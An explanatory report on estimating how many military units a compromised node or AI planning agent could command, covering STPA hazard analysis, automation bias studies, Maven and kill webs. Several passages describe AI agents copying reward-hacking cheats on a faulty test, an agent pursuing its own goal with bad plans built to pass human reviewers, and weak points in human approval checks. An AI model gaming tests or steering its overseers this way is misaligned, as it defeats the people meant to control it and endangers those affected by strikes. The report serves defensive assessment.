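Crews are the best part of the defence. A pilot can check an order against the morning's briefing and the view from the cockpit, and can refuse it. This protection weakens when the target is beyond the crew's own sensors, because the only evidence about it may come from the same network as the order. It also weakens when the order is urgent, or so routine that nobody would think to question it. How often crews accept bad advice has to be estimated separately.

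Voice confirmation adds a human check on the sender, but it may not be independent of the data link. Link 16's two secure voice channels run through the same terminals as its data. According to Northrop Grumman, voice stays understandable with up to 10% of its bits wrong, while encoded data can be recovered with up to 50% wrong. In poor reception, orders can therefore keep arriving after the crew has lost the voice channel for querying them. Some terminals have no voice function. An assessor should give full credit for voice confirmation only where crews confirm orders over a separate radio or telephone.

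Link 16's closed membership keeps out most attackers, because taking part requires keys and time slots, but it doesn't protect against a member that has been compromised. MITRE's *Detecting Malicious Insiders in Military Networks* explains that insiders are particularly hard to detect because they exploit legitimate access, and a compromised terminal has the same advantage.

Link 16 membership is also becoming less closed. Gateways pass messages between Link 16 and other networks, including satellite links and internet-style networks, so a recipient may be relying on a gateway to have checked a message. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Communication Systems* describes JTEN, a joint network laid over existing ones so that troops can communicate directly with another service's aircraft and vehicles. During test events in 2024 and 2025, participants used machines to assign tasks to sensors and carried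 out a joint kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

All of these protections are weakest when the recipient is uncrewed, because nobody is on board to notice that an order is odd or to question it by radio. The operator may be able to cancel a task, but this is a much weaker safeguard than requiring the operator's approval. If an aircraft starts its task unless the operator objects within a minute, and the operator is watching four aircraft, the assessor should count it as acting without approval.

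### The 40 units again

The assessor now asks what each group of units in the imagined force checks before carrying out a task. To keep the example simple, the same checks apply to every type of order.

| Units | What happens before they act | Number | Within direct command reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Software checks that the task came from the tasking server in the right format | 4 | 4 |
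| Crewed aircraft | The crew decides whether to accept the mission | 20 | 0 |
| Missile batteries | A second officer, who doesn't use the fires system for this, approves the order by speaking to the crew | 10 | 0 |
| Ships | The captain accepts orders only from the ship's own chain of command and confirms them with a named officer | 6 | 0 |

The agent's permission to write tasks to the server is enough to pass the only check on the 4 uncrewed aircraft. Direct command reach is therefore 4 of 40 units, or 10% of the force, compared with an intrusion reach of 40. Another 30 units (20 + 10) would act only if a crew or a second officer agreed. Whether they agree depends on how convincing the agent's output is, so these units belong in the estimate of influence reach. The 6 ships should ignore anything from outside their own chain if their captains follow the procedure.

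Reporting 4 alone would mislead a commander almost as much as reporting 40. The report should list the three groups separately, because different changes would move units from one group to another. If the force stored the second officer's approval in the fires system, an intruder there could control it, and direct reach would rise from 4 to 14. If uncrewed aircraft that accept tasks as the first four do replaced the 20 crewed ones, direct reach would rise from 4 to 24, even if no network link, software weakness or password changed.

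## Listing the orders that would do harm with hazard analysis

The AI planning agent's direct command reach is four uncrewed aircraft, but that figure doesn't show what a hostile order could make them do. An order to fly home early would lose the force a few hours of coastal watch, while an order to cross into a neutral country could start a diplomatic crisis. To sort orders by the harm they could do, an assessor can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues developed in the early 2000s.

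Older safety methods look for parts that might break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had permission to fire and the aircraft responded as its designers intended, so counting the units that obey the right people would not have revealed the problem.

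Leveson and Thomas set out four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning anything the people responsible find unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram in which orders run down from each controller to whatever it controls and feedback runs back up.
3. Take each order in turn and ask how it could produce a hazard. An order that would do so in a particular situation is an unsafe control action.
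4. Work out the scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, or stop a unit from carrying out a safe order.

To estimate reach, an assessor asks whether an order would arrive and whether the unit would obey. With STPA, the assessor asks which orders would do harm, in what situation, and what information would let somebody stop them. Direct command reach excludes the ten missile batteries because a second officer must approve their orders. The STPA list would still include an order for a battery to fire at a friendly aircraft, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst and list unsafe orders even where a safeguard exists.

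Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to deliberate attacks and named the result STPA-Sec. Analysts using it focus more on how the system could get into a state that leads to a loss than on who might want to put it there. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reasons that the same design could prevent an operator from ordering a launch whether by mistake or because an intruder tricked them.

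### Four ways one order can do harm

In the 40-unit force, the tasking server can re-task an uncrewed aircraft, and the planning agent can write such tasks to the server. Suppose the commanders name four losses: deaths, a lost aircraft, an unwatched coast and a crisis with a neutral neighbour. A border crossing, which barely affected the misuse scores in the dependency map, counts in STPA as soon as a commander names the loss it could cause. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

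- **H1:** an uncrewed aircraft leaves its permitted airspace, which excludes neutral territory and the routes of crewed aircraft.
- **H2:** part of the coast has no aircraft watching it.
- **H3:** an aircraft has too little fuel to reach a landing site.

| How the re-tasking order goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An aircraft on watch breaks down and the server doesn't send another | H2 |
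| Given when it should not be | The server sends an aircraft on a route across the neutral border | H1 |
| Wrong time or wrong order | The server sends a route and then cancels it, but the cancellation arrives first and the aircraft flies the cancelled route | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A task to watch an area ends before the relief arrives, or lasts until the aircraft is short of fuel | H2, H3 |

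Leveson and Thomas say that an order can lead to harm in only four ways. It can be missing, or it can be given and be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. The fourth applies only to orders that have a duration, such as a task to watch an area.

Command reach leaves out the withheld orders in the first row, because a withheld order tasks no unit. A compromised server could leave the coast unwatched by sending nothing, and a monitor that looks for suspicious orders would have none to examine.

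The analyst turns an unsafe control action into a design constraint by reversing it. The second row becomes "the tasking server must not send an uncrewed aircraft outside its permitted airspace". That guards against a programming error but not against an intruder in the server, so the constraint has to apply to the aircraft instead and becomes "an uncrewed aircraft must not leave its permitted airspace, whatever order it receives". Engineers could meet it by loading the boundary before take-off, from a system that neither the server nor the agent can change, and having the aircraft reject any route that crosses the boundary.

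The analyst then looks for ways the aircraft could still cross the border. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes by where the trouble starts:

- The server has accurate information and orders the crossing anyway, because of an intruder, a bug or an AI agent that puts its task before the border.
- The server acts on false information, such as a wrong position report.
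- The server sends a safe route, but something alters or delays it on the way.
- The aircraft receives a safe route and fails to follow it.

The onboard boundary blocks any bad route that reaches the aircraft, but it won't help if the aircraft is wrong about its own position, and somebody on the ground would then have to notice the error. Suppose the control structure shows that the operator sees each aircraft's position only through the tasking server. An intruder on that server could display the planned route while the aircraft flew another. Radar tracks on a separate screen would give the operator the feedback needed to intervene.

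### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights.

Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, examined the case with STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA. Nobody had hacked anything. All the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft, which gave the lead fighter a correct reply for about a second and then none. The trouble lay in what people knew and told one another:

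- Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other coalition aircraft entered. Commanders had exempted the helicopters from this rule without telling the F-15 pilots, who believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone.
- The helicopters were on a different radio frequency and lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, so the crews couldn't talk to each other.
- The F-15 pilots had learned to recognise Black Hawks mainly from photographs taken on the ground, none of which showed the extra fuel tanks these two carried.
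- The AWACS had one controller for the zone and another for the route to it. By habit the route controller kept the helicopters, so the zone controller didn't know they were inside.

When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar returns faded and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. The senior controller testified at his court martial that a data link was relaying the picture to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate position.

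Some of the most important unsafe control actions were orders and warnings that nobody gave. No controller told the fighters that friendly helicopters were in the area. The rules also made an officer on the AWACS responsible for approving attacks, but the lead pilot fired without waiting for approval. The officer expected pilots to ask, while some pilots believed they could decide for themselves when a threat was imminent. An authority graph drawn from the written rules would have shown a check that the pilots skipped.

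The commander of the whole operation had misleading feedback about which squadrons received the helicopters' schedules. He flew F-16s, and the briefings he attended included the schedules because the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them. He assumed every squadron received them, but the F-15 pilots had none.

This analysis is better evidence for how such accidents happen than for how well analysts could predict them. Leveson and colleagues knew the outcome, and an official familiar with the investigations said investigators had identified over 130 mistakes. An analyst working in 1993 would have had to pick out the important ones without knowing the outcome. The pilots' accounts are also unreliable because the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide at the time.

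### Looking for accidental missile launches

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency was about to deploy a ballistic missile defence system that joined radars, control software and interceptors developed in separate programmes. Each programme had its own safety work, but the agency also needed to know before deployment whether the combined system could launch an interceptor by accident.

Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, explain the assessment using a fictional system similar to the real one. Their main example is "Fire Enable", an order that makes a launch station ready to accept firing tasks. If the order is missing, nothing launches. If it is sent wrongly or too early, the station is ready when it should not be. If it arrives out of sequence with "Fire Disable", the station may stay ready after the need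 has passed. Stopping too soon does not apply, because the order is a single command.

The analysts then searched the design documents and interviewed developers to find out how a wrong Fire Enable could occur. They describe two ways:

- The fire control computer sends the order when an operator declares "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track, meaning a detected object that might be a missile. The software had three rules for retiring old tracks, and an operator could switch off all three. Tracks would then stay active indefinitely, and an accidental "weapons free" would enable firing with no threat in the sky.
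- For tests, staff connected the station to a simulated interceptor. After a switch to live interceptors, there was a short interval before the computer learned of the change, when it could send a test order to a live station.

Every component in these two scenarios works as its designers intended. Leveson adds a third scenario, in which the computer enables firing, then identifies the target as friendly and disables firing. The two orders travel on different channels, so a delayed "enable" could arrive after the "disable" and leave the station ready to fire.

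According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), analysts assessing the real system found several previously unknown scenarios for inadvertent launch, and the agency used the results to plan changes before deployment and field tests. This is stronger evidence than the Black Hawk analysis because they found the problems before any accident. But the published details describe the fictional system, so outsiders can't judge how likely or serious the real problems were.

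The assessment's findings also depend heavily on the losses chosen at the start. Pereira and colleagues marked a missing Fire Enable as harmless because they were studying accidental launch, though they noted that it might matter for the mission. An intruder who withheld the order would leave the defended area open to attack. An assessment of compromised nodes should list both firing wrongly and failing to fire.

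### When the controller is an AI agent

In STPA, every controller has a process model, its representation of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and ordinary software's is stored data that an engineer can inspect. An AI agent's process model is spread through a trained model, so engineers can't simply look it up. They can still list the agent's unsafe orders, because that requires knowing only the order and the situation, but they will struggle to explain why the agent would give one.

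Writing about nuclear command, Leveson calls AI "unassurable" and argues that no analysis method can make it trustworthy enough in the foreseeable future. She also reports that STPA and related tools were widely used on the autonomous systems in cars, and increasingly on commercial aircraft, while defence had only begun to adopt them. These positions are compatible if engineers use STPA to decide which limits to build around the software and don't treat the analysis as proof that the software is safe.

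The onboard boundary blocks a border crossing whatever the planning agent's reason for ordering it. Other harmful orders are harder to block with a fixed rule. For example, a rule would have to predict an ambush to reject a patrol route that leads an aircraft into it.

### Comparisons with older methods, and three objections

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. One older method, fault tree analysis, works back from an accident through the failures that could produce it. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had been in an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. This result is the most persuasive, because a longer list of causes is no better if the extra ones could never happen. However, Leveson and Thomas teach STPA, and their handbook deliberately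 omits references to the studies. Leveson also states that Air Force evaluations found the security version of STPA much more effective, but cites a dissertation by Young, who helped create that version.

STPA gives no probabilities, which some see as a weakness. Its defenders reply that failure rates suit parts that wear out at random, and software doesn't wear out. As *An STPA Primer* (2013) explains, software can be perfectly reliable, doing the same thing every time, and still be unsafe if its instructions are unsafe. This is a good reason to distrust a failure rate for the tasking server, but commanders still need to know what to fix first. In *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) adapted the US military's risk matrix, which rates each risk by probability and severity. They replaced probability with the effectiveness of the measures against the hazard,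 and tried the result on a future military helicopter. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats ranking as an extension to the basic method. Neither approach estimates how many units a compromised system could command.

Critics can also point out that the results depend on the analysts and their diagram. Pereira and colleagues reply that the method tells analysts what to consider and to stop once they have examined every order. Leveson and Thomas add that mistaking an order for feedback usually does little damage, since the next step also covers missing and delayed feedback. But a line missing from the diagram is more serious. If nobody drew the agent's permission to write to the tasking server, the analysts could finish without considering it.

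The assessor can reduce this risk by checking the diagram against the network, identity and authority graphs. In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) did something similar for an uncrewed reconnaissance mission. They combined STPA-Sec with a graph of the system's components, added known kinds of attack from public databases, and traced each one up to the mission requirements it threatened. This can shorten the list of components to examine, although they accept that in the worst case a mission depends on all of them.

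*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* makes a third criticism, that the security version neglects the secrecy of data. Leveson and Thomas do let analysts count a leak of sensitive information as a loss. But a node that copies the day's flight plan gives no order, so analysts who work through the orders one by one may miss the leak. This matters less for command reach than for the whole blast radius.

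### Weighting reach by harm

STPA's output can correct a weakness in the count of units. For each unit within direct command reach, the assessor finds the most harmful order it would obey from the compromised node and gives that order a weight between 0 and 1. With *O(c,u)* for the orders that unit *u* would obey from node *c*, and *h(u,o)* for the weight of order *o* to that unit, the weighted reach is

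$$W(c)=\sum_{u\in R_{\text{dir}}(c)}\ \max_{o\in O(c,u)} h(u,o)$$

The table applies this to four possible designs for the uncrewed aircraft. The weights are invented. In practice, they would come from the commanders who named the losses.

| Design of the four aircraft | Worst order they would obey | Weight | Direct reach | Weighted reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, and fire on the server's order | Fire on friendly troops | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
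| Unarmed, and fly to any coordinates | Leave permitted airspace | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Unarmed, with the onboard boundary | Stay out until fuel runs short | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Accept only an order to return home | Leave the coast unwatched | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

Direct command reach is 4 in every row, so the plain count would not reflect the benefit of adding the boundary. The weighted figure falls from 2.0 to 0.8.

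The total should be treated with caution because commanders may disagree widely about the weights. They can usually say which of two losses is worse, but a weight also requires them to say how much worse. Adding the weights also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of units, which is not always true. For example, the coast may still be covered if one of four aircraft is sent home, but not if all four are.

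Very different situations can also produce the same total. Four aircraft that would fire on friendly troops score 4.0. All 40 units would also score 4.0 if each could only be ordered home. An assessor should report the number of units in each group and the worst order that group would obey, and list withheld orders separately.

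## Counting influence through people and other AI agents

In the 40-unit force, the planning agent can task only four uncrewed aircraft by itself. Another 30 units, the 20 crewed aircraft and 10 missile batteries, act only when a person agrees, and that person may be reading a plan the agent wrote. To estimate influence reach, an assessor needs to know which units a node's output covers and how likely people are to accept that output when it is wrong. The plans show which units they cover, but the assessor has to estimate the acceptance rate from a small number of experiments.

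### Software that recommends strikes

Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for finding targets and planning strikes, and Palantir is its lead contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains how it works. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video, and analysts review the marks on a single map. When a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike from the same screen. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

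In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before. Pentagon officials later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September.

Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A false entry in Maven, as in the Army's common data layer, could affect the detection, the ranking of options and the order without anyone copying it between systems.

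The work also takes fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of the Iraq war's best targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison doesn't cover how many errors each group caught. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. The real first day involved more staff, who had presumably chosen many targets long before. Even so, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

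The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the software "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is right, it has no direct command reach, and any reach it has comes through the commanders who read its options.

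Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, explained in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that staff likewise used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, much like a chatbot on the Pentagon's classified networks, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. A false summary from such a system can still lead an officer to send aircraft to the wrong place.

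### How often people follow wrong advice

Psychologists call over-reliance on automated advice automation bias, and the rejection of good automated advice algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to disasters. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries, together with a habit of leaving the batteries on automatic settings, led to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

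People who over-rely on a system may act on a wrong prompt or fail to act because no prompt appeared. An early flight-simulator experiment, reported in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), tested 80 students for both errors. Influence reach, like the other measures of command reach, includes only the first.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries ten aircraft each and gave them a few seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, most participants received advice that was right or wrong at random. The advice was described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answers.

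The people given advice changed 23% of their answers. That figure includes cases where the advice agreed with their first answer, so they probably changed their answers more often when the advice contradicted them. It also includes both sensible and mistaken changes, so it isn't an acceptance rate for bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues separated the two. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

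| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

An assessor needs the last row, because the first two divide by all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. The second row also seems to overstate under-reliance. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of trial had an AI adviser, which gives about 524 trials with an adviser across all cadets. The analysis has 516, so it must include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who was already right, received correct advice and changed nothing would therefore count as having rejected it. The advice was correct in about half the trials, so if such cases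 were not counted as rejections, the table would mean that cadets refused nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

Even 8.3% may be too low for a headquarters. The participants chose an answer before they saw any advice, while a planner who opens a ranked list of options may have no answer of their own to compare it with. The errors in the experiment's advice were also random, whereas an intruder, or an AI agent pursuing its own goal, could choose the bad plan that looks most like a good one.

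### Training, time pressure and independent checks

The cadets made fewer than half as many of these errors as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task before any advice, getting 77% of practice answers right against the civilians' 52%, although the difference in errors remained after the analysis adjusted for this. The civilians also took the test three years earlier.

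People who know a little about AI may be more easily swayed by its advice than people who know less. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Staff who have just finished a short course on a new tool could be the most likely to trust it.

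People also rely more on an adviser with a good record. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. This makes sense if the adviser is honest, but a compromised agent keeps the reputation it earned before it was compromised. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. When one AI model replaces another, staff keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

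In harder rounds, with less time and more of the aircraft hidden, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The increase is small, but people had only seconds in the easier rounds too, and neither version resembles working the tenth hour of a night shift. Studies with more realistic tasks also found a problem. Cummings, an engineer who studies how operators work with automation, helped test a simple decision aid for the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias.

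Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best protection is to make people verify advice independently. None of these experiments measured how much a second reviewer would help. If the first reviewer accepts a bad plan with probability *p*, and the second accepts it with probability *q* once the first has done so, the plan gets through with probability

$$p\times q$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 1/3, the result is 0.3. But if both reviewers read the same screen, and the same compromised agent supplies what it shows, *q* could be close to 1 and the second review would add almost no protection.

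### Agents that act on other agents' output

More and more of the readers are AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, testing whether they copy one another's misconduct. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone used the trick. In teams with a shared record of each member's work, 94% used it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

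An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw one in the record went on to cheat. Similarly, a bad plan that an officer has refused could keep influencing other agents in a headquarters if it stays in the shared files. An officer's approval could do more damage, because each agent that later reads the plan would see it marked as approved.

In a further experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always behaved honestly. Among the remaining 191, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% (about 57 agents) over three rounds, although the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

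These rates may not carry over to military planning. The cheat gave agents a way to pass a test they would otherwise fail, and copying a bad patrol plan offers no such reward. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The rates also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An assessor would need to measure the rate for the models a force uses.

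Before measuring rates, the assessor has to know which agents can influence which others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) maps this by linking one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, an organisation leaves out links between agents whose permissions are closer than a threshold it sets.

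For each agent, Parisel calculates two radii. If *A(U)* is the set of actions that agent *U* may take, and *E(U)* adds the actions of every agent it can influence through any chain of links, then

$$\beta_{\text{direct}}(U)=\max_{a,b\in A(U)} d(a,b),\qquad \beta_{\text{effective}}(U)=\max_{a,b\in E(U)} d(a,b)$$

The distance *d* between two actions is larger when they belong to parts of the organisation that are further apart, and when the data involved are more sensitive. In one of his examples, an agent can write only to a feed of market rates and a queue, both in a finance department. A second agent reads that queue and can also read a signing key in the engineering department. The first agent's direct radius is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. Its effective radius is 1.75/8, or about 0.22, which is four times as large even though it received no new permissions.

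To use this for command reach, an assessor would have to change it in three ways:

- Set the threshold at zero, so that every link counts.
- Add the people who read agents' output, because the map contains only agents.
- Count the units that each person or agent can task, because the distance depends on where an action takes place and not on what it does. Reading a launcher's status and ordering it to fire would be zero distance apart if both used the same system.

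Parisel describes the result as worst-case exposure, not as evidence that one agent can command another. The calculation in effect assumes that every agent accepts whatever reaches it, so it gives an upper limit on influence reach rather than an expected value.

The limit will be too low if the map omits agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official described staff enthusiastically building their own agents and acknowledged that governing all of them would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

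### Calculating influence reach for the 40 units

Suppose the planning agent produces a bad plan for the 20 crewed aircraft and 10 batteries. Let *p* be the probability that the plan gets past everyone who could stop it, including the crews, who may refuse an order. Influence reach is then 30 × *p*. The agent can task the four uncrewed aircraft without anyone's approval, so the assessor adds four to get the expected total number of units the agent could task.

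| Where the acceptance rate comes from | Rate | Influence reach | With the 4 uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets in the aircraft test | 0.083 | 2.5 | 6.5 of 40 |
| Civilians in the aircraft test | 0.182 | 5.5 | 9.5 of 40 |
| Assumed, with an independent check | 0.3 | 9 | 13 of 40 |
| Assumed, with staff who rarely question the agent | 0.9 | 27 | 31 of 40 |

The two assumed rates are much higher than the measured ones. An assessor could justify 0.9 if staff approve almost every plan the agent produces and a bad plan looks like the others. The total ranges from under a fifth of the force to more than three quarters, depending on a number that nobody in the imagined force has measured.

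The ships are absent because their captains accept orders only from their own chain of command. If someone in that chain used a second AI agent that read the first one's plans, a false plan could reach the captains as an order from a trusted colleague, and all 40 units would be at risk.

### Why the average misleads

As in the earlier example of one officer deciding for ten units, if one officer accepts or rejects the whole plan, all 30 units act with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise none do. Adding the four uncrewed aircraft makes the total either 34 or 4, although the expected total is 31.

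The worst outcome becomes less likely when several people share the decision, as the table shows. It assumes that each decision is independent of the others:

| Who approves the plan | Average at 0.9 | Chance that all 30 act | Average at 0.3 | Chance that all 30 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer for all 30 units | 27 | 90% | 9 | 30% |
| Three officers for 10 units each | 27 | 73% | 9 | 2.7% |
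| 30 officers for one unit each | 27 | 4% | 9 | Practically zero |

With a single approving officer, the independent check makes the worst outcome less frequent but does not reduce its size. A commander who hears that the check cuts influence reach from 27 to 9 may wrongly conclude that the force could lose control of at most about nine units. Several officers give less protection than the table suggests if they all rely on the same false information, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

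The estimate also depends on the length of time it covers. If each bad plan has a 0.3 chance of getting through and the agent produces five in a day, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This assumes that rejected plans don't make anyone suspicious.

### Measuring acceptance in a real headquarters

To replace the assumed rates with measured ones, a force would have to put bad plans into its normal workflow and count how many get through, with a safeguard to keep any of them from becoming real orders. Staff could be told that tests happen, but not which plans are tests. The bad plans would need to look as convincing as a capable adversary could make them. The force should also count how many good plans get through, since staff who reject everything would score perfectly on the bad ones.

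Records of how long each reviewer spent on a plan and whether they opened the underlying data would be more useful than records of how often staff override the software, because override records don't show which recommendations were wrong.

If staff accept about 30% of bad plans, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 bad plans, provided each decision is independent. If staff rejected all of the first 30, the true acceptance rate could still be about 10%. Bad plans should also be rare, because people who expect them check more carefully. At two a week, 80 would take 40 weeks, and in that time the force might replace its staff or the AI model.

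No public source gives the share of Maven's recommendations that staff reject, the time they spend on each, or the number of wrong ones they catch. The Pentagon has published no such figures for Agent Network either. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for tests with experienced officers, non-commissioned officers and other services, as well as experiments on whole teams. Without such evidence, an assessor of the imagined force can report influence reach only as a range of about 2 to 27 units, with 30 as the worst outcome for this plan.

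## Estimating reach in a network that keeps changing

All the counts so far for the 40-unit force are based on each unit staying under one control system. Armed forces are developing software that would choose a new combination of sensor, commander and weapon for each task. A force organised this way is called a kill web, and a map of it may be accurate for only an hour.

### Kill webs and mosaic warfare

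In a traditional kill chain, a particular radar reports to a particular headquarters, which directs particular launchers. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, wants commanders to pick from a list of crewed and uncrewed systems and fit them together like tiles, an idea it calls mosaic warfare. According to Breaking Defense (2019), the battle plan doesn't exist until a field commander builds it from whatever is available.

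*Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs* describes a DARPA programme that borrows its method from online shopping. Commanders who need something done are the buyers, units from any service are the suppliers, and software matches their bids and offers. Suppliers can offer an effect without revealing how they will achieve it, which protects secrets but means that an assessor also needs to see the suppliers' side of the marketplace.

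DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an Air Force demonstration of the software that year. The software compared thousands of options for stopping incoming cruise missiles and recommended one to the commander. Once the commander had chosen, it sent the plan to a fire control system, which used automated Link 16 messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. Another DARPA tool, STITCHES, generated the software connecting systems that had never worked together, without changing their hardware. Each such connection adds a line to the assessor's map.

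*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a DARPA-funded study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes how a whole force might work this way. A commander sets the tasks and chooses which units to make available. The units then "bid" for tasks, and the software assembles plans from the bids. Units that are closer or better equipped make better bids. Commanders control whichever units they can currently communicate with. If jamming splits the force, the software divides it into cells, each with its own commander, so losing a radio link can change who controls a unit.

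The study tested the idea in three war games set around 2035, with mosaic and traditional teams of roughly equal strength. In the hardest game, an attack on radars and missiles in East Africa, only the mosaic teams achieved their objective. The games assumed that the software, communications and supplies would work. The mosaic side also had more players, and the enemy followed a script.

The most useful finding for command reach is that players tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the simplified software used in the games, and some players did reject plans or ask for explanations. But a player who rejected all three plans could not write another and had to change the task and run the software again, so every alternative also came from the software.

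### What forces were using by 2026

O’Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, in *Distributed Kill Chains*, a 2021 report from the research organisation RAND, set out four stages on the way to mosaic warfare:

1. Engineers join existing systems by hand into one fixed chain.
2. Engineers prepare systems for several different arrangements.
3. Software helps to choose a ready-made web before a mission.
4. Commanders compose new webs during a campaign.

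RAND could give examples only for the first two. Its example of a fixed chain was a US Navy project that lets one platform detect a missile beyond the horizon and another shoot it down. The Navy spent more than 20 years on live-fire tests for it. A mosaic force would have far too many possible chains to test each one this way. *Acquiring a Mosaic Force* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021), also from RAND, describes DARPA's vision as harder to bring into service than any single programme or technology.

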